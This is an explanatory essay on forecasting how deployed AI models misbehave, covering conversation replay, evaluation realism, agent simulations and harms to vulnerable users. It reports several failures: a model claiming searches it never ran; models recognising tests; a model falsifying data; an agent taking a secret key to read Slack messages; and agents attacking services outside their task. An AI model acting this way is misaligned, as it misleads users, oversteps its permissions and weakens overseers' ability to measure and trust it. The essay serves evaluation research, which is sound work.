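In *calculator hacking*, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 per 100,000 to 1.7, but the actual rate tripled to 35.2.

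To find out what went wrong, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply to openings from its own real conversations. If the simulation copied the product perfectly, this would reproduce the actual rate. The total error is then a product of two parts:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on old openings / rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings / actual rate)

The first part shows the effect of changes in what people ask and how conversations develop. The second shows the effect of differences between the simulation and the product. The second part accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been wrong by about 2.5-fold. OpenAI suspects that the main cause was a difference in how it generated the replies, which it has since fixed. Only another round of forecasts can show whether the fix works.

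#### Bad replies and injuries

The rates in the table measure how often a grader marked replies as bad, not how many people were harmed. GPT-5.4 engaged in calculator hacking almost ten times as often as it gave unsafe help with self-harm, but most people misled about a web search lose very little. At a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, a billion replies would include 37,000 unsafe ones about self-harm. How many of those hurt someone would depend on who read them and what those people did next. Replaying conversations can't measure this because users never see the new replies.

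### Whose conversations the forecast covers

The simulation used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise (the version for large organisations), the API (which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models) and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent). It also excluded employees' conversations, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. If failures are more common in the excluded traffic, the forecast would be too low for use as a whole. For example, if that traffic made up 30% of all use and had five times the failure rate of the rest, the overall rate would be 2.2 times the forecast. People may also choose temporary chats for the subjects they find most sensitive.

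Even within the traffic the forecast covers, the failure rate changes over time. For the typical kind of bad reply, one model's rate varied more from week to week than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the instructions it gives the model, so the weekly figures don't isolate the effect of users. Still, a measured failure rate depends on the fortnight in which it was measured as well as on the model. Williams and colleagues took conversation openings from a long period, and now think the most recent conversations might have been a better choice.

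A new model can also change what people ask for, because few people keep asking a model to do things it can't. Successive GPT-5 models were similar enough that openings from old conversations worked fairly well. Williams and colleagues warn that this may not hold after a large jump in what models can do.

Replaying a single reply also misses how the new model would change a conversation over many turns, because the earlier replies came from the old model. If the new model is more flattering, a user who talks to it for an hour may end up in a conversation that the old model would not have produced. Simulating several turns requires something to stand in for the user, and in early experiments it did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

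#### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI can replay OpenAI's private conversations. To see whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Yu and colleagues used to weight benchmark results. Yu and colleagues assumed that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses benchmark prompts. Replaying the conversations makes that assumption unnecessary.

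The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent conversations. Forecasts made with WildChat were also correct about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The graders used a model's private reasoning to judge honesty, but outsiders usually can't read that either. Without it, the average error for honesty-related behaviours rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be due to chance.

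An auditor could use the public version to compare several companies' models on the same conversations. It can distinguish a common failure from a rare one, but a 1.5-fold difference between two companies would be well within its usual error. WildChat's conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024, came from people using ChatGPT, so they may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of rivals' models.

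### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of real openings is that they don't look like a test. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also checked GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) and for *metagaming*, OpenAI's term for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor the model.

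| | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covert misbehaviour) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests that tempt the model to cheat | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Across the traditional tests in the study, the detector labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. Its reasoning suggests it mostly relied on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mislabelled often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

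Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 99% of test cases, the evaluator will measure a failure rate of 0.01%. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, users will meet a failure rate of 0.95%, which is 95 times as high. Adding a million more prompts of the same kind would make the evaluator's estimate more precise but no closer to 0.95%. A replay that the model takes for a test 5% of the time would give the correct rate.

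This is an extreme case, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unless asked, or may behave the same way regardless. A model's written reasoning gives some evidence of whether thinking about tests affects its decisions. A grader that read GPT-5.2's reasoning and actions rated the influence of metagaming on its decisions at about 50 out of 100 in the scheming tests and below 0.1 in real conversations. But written reasoning is an incomplete record, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

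Tests can also exaggerate the danger of real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card describes tests by AISI in which the model had to solve difficult hacking problems in a simulated environment. When its instructions didn't mention internet access, it attacked simulated software projects outside the task in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the test exaggerates the danger. However, AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated before they overstepped their limits. A model that makes this mistake could do real damage because it thinks its actions have no real consequences.

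Newer models show more awareness of tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a roughly 200-fold drop in the rate. Across Apollo's tests, however, Astra mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41% of samples at one high setting of reasoning effort and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, GPT-6.2 Astra shows still more signs of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz expects future models in the series to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course.

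### Replaying the work of agents

Replay is harder for AI agents, which edit files, run programs and send requests to other computers. A developer can't let an unreleased model do these things on live systems, since the model might cause the damage that the simulation is supposed to forecast. The developer also can't easily restore every outside system to its state during the original conversation.

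Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the result of each action. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given Codex. A judge, also a language model, saw the real and simulated versions of each task and tried to pick the real one. With little information, the simulator fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past results and read-only access to network services. With these, it fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. They had tuned the simulator against this judge, so a different judge might spot the simulations more often.

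OpenAI published a simulation of this kind in the GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one grade 3 case, an employee asked Astra why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

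Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 and Sol received 73. Neither received any at grade 4. If the flags are independent, the true reduction is probably between 30% and 70%. In a stress test from the same card, the models faced extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a neighbouring service. Sol made a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Severe misbehaviour fell by only about half in replays of ordinary work, so using the stress test as a forecast could have overstated the improvement.

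This replay resembled real use less convincingly than the ChatGPT replay did. The judge mistook Astra's version of a task for the real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. Several models produced the original work, so the comparison with it reflects differences between models as well as flaws in the simulation. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. OpenAI cautions that employees' tasks differ from customers', and treats the result more as evidence about risk inside the company than as a direct measure of safety outside it.

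### Making tests more realistic

Evaluators can also keep their invented scenarios and make them more like real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tries this with Petri, a tool in which one language model acts out a scenario to test how another behaves. In the paper's first technique, the model running the test drafts four versions of each move. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft twice, then picks the one that looks most like real use.

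The researchers measured realism by showing a copy of the tested model one transcript from a test and one from a real conversation, and asking which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the test transcript half the time.

| Model under test | Ordinary test wins | Refined test wins |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
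| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Every model rated the refined tests as more realistic, but all the figures are still far below 50%. Subject matter may explain some of the gap, since the real transcripts were ordinary chats and a sabotage scenario will stand out among them however well it is written. The second technique runs the model in the software that coding agents really use, such as Claude Code. On coding scenarios, it raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but no other model's figure was above 3%. Combining the techniques worked better than using either alone.

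More realistic scenarios made Sonnet 4.6 behave worse and GPT-5.5 behave better. Sonnet 4.6 refused when the harm was explicit in a scenario, but often went along when the same harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5's worst conduct was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, which only the cruder scenarios provoked. Comparing the two models on the cruder scenarios could therefore mislead an evaluator about both.

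As a tester refines each move to make it more realistic, the scenario tends to drift further from the behaviour it was supposed to test. Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that using the same amount of compute for longer tests with more attempts produced worse behaviour, though in less realistic scenarios. Unlike a replay, their techniques can create a situation that almost never occurs in ordinary use, but they don't estimate how often it will occur. A developer therefore needs a realistic test to find out whether a model would sabotage a safety experiment, and a replay to find out how often it will mislead customers.

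### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. At a billion conversations a week, the failure would still happen about 100 times a week. An evaluator would need to replay about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at a failure rate of about one in 200,000 messages.

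The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher detection limit. OpenAI's audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kinds. Williams and colleagues assume that the audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times, and calculate that it would probably have caught anything more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. A new misbehaviour just below that limit could occur almost 29,000 times in a billion replies.

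One suggested remedy is to sample more heavily where failures are likely and then correct for the oversampling. Messages about suicide and self-harm make up about 0.05% of ChatGPT's traffic, so a random sample of 1 million would contain about 500. A developer could instead replay 50,000 of them and multiply the failure rate by 0.0005 to get these messages' contribution to the overall rate. This gives 100 times as much data on the subject, but the developer has to know in advance which subjects to look at and be able to find the messages reliably.

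Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare replies to a given message. They alter the model's internal activity to create a less safe version, sample replies from it, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version. Suppose 200 of 500 replies from the less safe version are harmful, and each of those is 4,000 times as likely under that version as under the original. The original's chance of giving a harmful reply is then about 0.4/4,000, or one in 10,000. An evaluator could combine this method with replay by applying it to real messages, though that would take far more computation than generating one reply to each.

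Another approach is to extrapolate from the worst results in a small sample to the worst in a large one, as Jones and colleagues did. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows how this can fail. It tested eleven language models on toxic prompts from WildChat and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score in deployment was too low for all eleven. Such forecasts fail when real use includes a rare kind of input that the evaluation set lacks, because the trend among familiar inputs doesn't reflect it. The paper proposes training models so that their worst failures follow a more predictable pattern, and reports much better forecasts with little or no loss of safety. It also warns that provoking many severe failures in order to count them may be dangerous, even in a test.

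If a failure depends on a capability that only the new model has, and no old conversation gives the model a chance to use it, taking more samples from those conversations will not reveal the failure. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that developers keep using stress tests and red teams for such risks.

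## Which users are harmed, and what changes for them

Even an accurate forecast of a model's bad replies doesn't show which users those replies will harm, or which of those users would have suffered the same harm without them.

### The same answer for different people

Kempermann and colleagues had a model rate the safety of chatbots' advice for users of low, medium and high vulnerability. They recruited people with experience in health care or financial advice to invent the users, each described by 14 facts such as income and debt. Without information about the user, the model rated the advice at about 5 out of 7. Given a description of a highly vulnerable user, it lowered the score to about 3. For users of low vulnerability, the scores were between 5 and 6, so a rating that ignored the user was, if anything, slightly too cautious. For users of medium vulnerability, the scores stayed near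 5 on financial questions but fell to about 4 on health.

Real users can tell a chatbot about themselves, so a second experiment added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. This raised the ratings for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating the same advice got from a judge that hadn't seen the client's profile. The researchers chose the facts from two lists, one ranked by how relevant professionals thought each fact was to safety and the other by how likely regular chatbot users said they would be to mention it. The results hardly differed because the lists mostly matched, sharing an average of 4.5 of their top five facts on health. Users' choice of facts therefore seems to explain little of the remaining gap. Five facts may be too few, or the chatbots may use them too little. People may also reveal less in practice than they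 say they would.

These ratings have no baseline. Someone who is poor, isolated and ill runs a higher risk from almost any advice, and from getting none. To learn whether a chatbot leaves such a person worse off, an evaluator would also have to rate what that person would do without it.

Some groups may also get bad answers more often than others. In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) gave three models 175 prompts about disability. People with disabilities helped define what counts as harm, and two raters from a panel of four judged each of the 525 responses. In one harmful response, a model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done.

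Where both raters agreed, 38.2% of the responses about vision were harmful, nearly three times the 12.8% for neurodiversity and learning. But the raters disagreed about 143 responses, 27% of the total. After a fifth person settled these, the rates were 37.3% and 17.5%, about a twofold difference. The paper's conclusion gives the threefold figure. The twofold figure covers every response, but it relies on the fifth rater, who had no lived experience of disability and flagged fewer of the subtle harms.

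The gap appeared across models and in nine of the ten kinds of harm that applied to vision, so no single model or topic explains it. But it depends on which prompts the team wrote for each disability, and 54% of all the prompts were adversarial, so the rates don't show how often a blind person's ordinary conversations go wrong. The benign prompts come closer to showing that, and 13.9% of them produced a harmful response. A developer could easily miss such failures, because two automatic filters that Kim and colleagues tried flagged only 1% and 2% of the harmful responses.

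#### When the average improves and the worst-off do not

An average over all users can fall while the people most at risk get worse answers. In this invented example, a developer replaces an old model with a new one:

| | Share of users | Bad answers, old model | Bad answers, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly vulnerable users | 5% | 4% | 8% |
| Everyone else | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| All users | 100% | 2.10% | 1.35% |

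The overall rate of bad answers falls by more than a third, but vulnerable users get twice as many as before, so total harm may rise. If a bad answer does ten times as much harm to a vulnerable user as to anyone else, the new model does about 27% more harm than the old one. The two models do equal harm if the ratio is 4.75.

A random sample of 1,000 users would include only about 50 vulnerable people, too few to reveal the change, so the evaluator needs a separate, larger sample of them.

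### From small shares to large numbers

Besides the 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, OpenAI estimated in October 2025 what share show signs of two other kinds of trouble. *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, an article from the same week, puts the chatbot's weekly users at more than 800 million. On that figure the shares come to:

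| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Adding the rows would count some people twice, because some users show more than one sign. The weekly figures also aren't enough to work out a yearly total. If the same 1.2 million people showed suicidal intent every week, the yearly total would also be 1.2 million, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 62 million. The actual total must be between the two, and a health service planning for these users would need a more precise figure.

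In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for a less obvious kind of harm, *disempowerment*, in which a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals a user's values, they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, for instance when Claude confirms a user's delusion. They separately counted conversations with signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user regretting having sent a message that Claude wrote.

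| In the conversation | Share | Number in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The user seems severely vulnerable | about 1 in 300 | about 330,000 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |

Sharma and colleagues consider 100 million conversations a day a conservative figure for a large chatbot. The last column assumes that such a chatbot's users resemble Claude's, which the researchers doubt because different models attract different people and respond differently. They looked for signs of actual distortion in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 48,000 by 76,000 does not show that 63% of the severe cases showed actual distortion.

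These shares depend on what else people use the chatbot for, as does the rate of political bias across all ChatGPT responses. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up around 40% of the total.

### Who is present and what the chatbot caused

Many of the people who mention suicide to ChatGPT were probably already thinking of it. Suppose that 1,000 of these 1.2 million people would come to serious harm in a given week without the chatbot. If 900 come to serious harm with it, the chatbot has spared 100 people, and if 1,100 do, it has harmed 100. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% would be the same in both cases.

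The Claude study has this problem even where it finds signs of actual distortion. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by agreeing with what users already thought, and users often asked it to confirm their suspicions. Some of them would have reached the same conclusion alone or found agreement elsewhere. But many people who act on bad advice never return to the conversation to say so, which is why Sharma and colleagues regard their figures as a probable lower bound on how often disempowerment occurs. That is reasonable, but the figures are not a lower bound on how much disempowerment Claude causes.

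Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the share with potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released the Claude 4 models. The rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. The researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

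User ratings are a poor way to detect harm, because the most thoroughly misled users are the least likely to complain. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, and so did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval fell below average only when users regretted something they had done or a judgement they had made.

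To measure a chatbot's effects, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who do not use it, or who use a different version. Comparing users with non-users could mislead them, since lonely people may turn to chatbots more often. A developer could avoid this problem by giving a new model to a randomly chosen half of its users first, then comparing how the two halves fare. If 1% of at-risk users normally needed emergency care within a month, and the new model reduced that to 0.9%, the study would need about 148,000 at-risk people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT has enough such users in a single week. Finding out what happens to them is harder, because it requires their consent and either access to medical records or follow-up interviews. Even then, the study would not show whether either model is better than no chatbot.

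A trial in Kenya shows how much the comparison group matters, although its AI advised health workers rather than patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients at primary care clinics, to work with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of the 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the model and 94 of the 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. Without the second group, readers might have blamed the AI for some of the 102 failures. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the model, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The trial is therefore compatible with a substantial benefit or a small harm.

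### Persuasion on request and in ordinary use

In persuasion experiments, researchers usually pay people to discuss a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. This measures how persuasive the chatbot can be once such a conversation takes place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared this with what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during everyday use.

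The researchers built their own chatbot and had American voters use it for four weeks to get to know it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

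The open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 24.9). Eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7). On a more precise measure that combined three questions, the effects were 0.36 standard deviations for the open conversation and 0.034 for the covert argument.

Limited exposure explains part of this tenfold difference. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of meeting the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group's average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect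 of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who met the argument because of the instructions. Exposure therefore accounts for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of five may be because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. The sentences about basic income had a median length of 54 words in total in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one.

Timing may matter too, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas people in the covert group might have read the argument weeks before the final survey. In an earlier test on the same platform, they directed users to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded by the same proportion, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.22, still six times the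 covert effect.

A forecast of the effect on public opinion has to account for both how far a conversation moves people and how many people have one. If one user in 50 had a conversation like the open one and moved by 21 points, average opinion among users would shift by about 0.4 points. That may be too high, because people who choose to discuss politics are likely to hold firmer views than people who are paid to discuss it.

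A company might be able to shift support by more than the 1 point measured in the study, because the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained. A company could train its model to be more persuasive or have it raise politics more often, but users would notice this more easily. Participants already rated the covert chatbot as somewhat more biased and were less willing to keep using it. In other ways, the researchers made persuasion easier than it would normally be, by paying people to hold at least ten conversations a week and choosing a subject on which few Americans have fixed opinions. A 1-point shift could still decide a close election, though the results are also consistent with no shift in support.

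### Medical advice in the hands of the public

People can also get less from a chatbot than its test scores suggest. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten medical scenarios, name conditions that might explain the symptoms, and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge.

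When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. People without an assigned model chose the right action about as often as those with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Using the models therefore made people less likely to name a relevant condition and made little difference to whether they chose the right action, although testing the models alone would have suggested a large benefit.

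The transcripts show why the benefit disappeared. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only some of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, the user often didn't adopt it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers were correct. Users were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

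The wording of a message could also change the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Exam questions and simulated patients would not have predicted these results. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where people using them scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models acting as patients, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real people's results. This is a reason for caution about *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which proposes testing with simulated patients before running costly human studies. In its own test on 60 difficult cases, junior doctors reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time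 and AI models 27%. That is useful evidence about how well a model questions a patient, but it doesn't show what an anxious person at home would tell the model or do with its answer.

The three models in the trial date from 2024, and there seems to be no public repeat with newer ones. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) still relies on the trial for its evidence about patients. It uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's vague worry and the tidy case descriptions in most tests. A newer model might narrow this gap by asking better questions, and might help users choose among possible conditions by suggesting fewer wrong ones. How much either change would improve people's decisions is unknown.

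*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a more recent trial, which ran on Google's health app from November 2025 to May 2026. It compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with AI agents designed to prepare patients for a doctor's appointment. Its participants had real upcoming appointments, unlike the people in Bean and colleagues' scenarios. Because every group used AI, the trial can show which design prepares patients better, but not whether they would have been as well prepared without AI.
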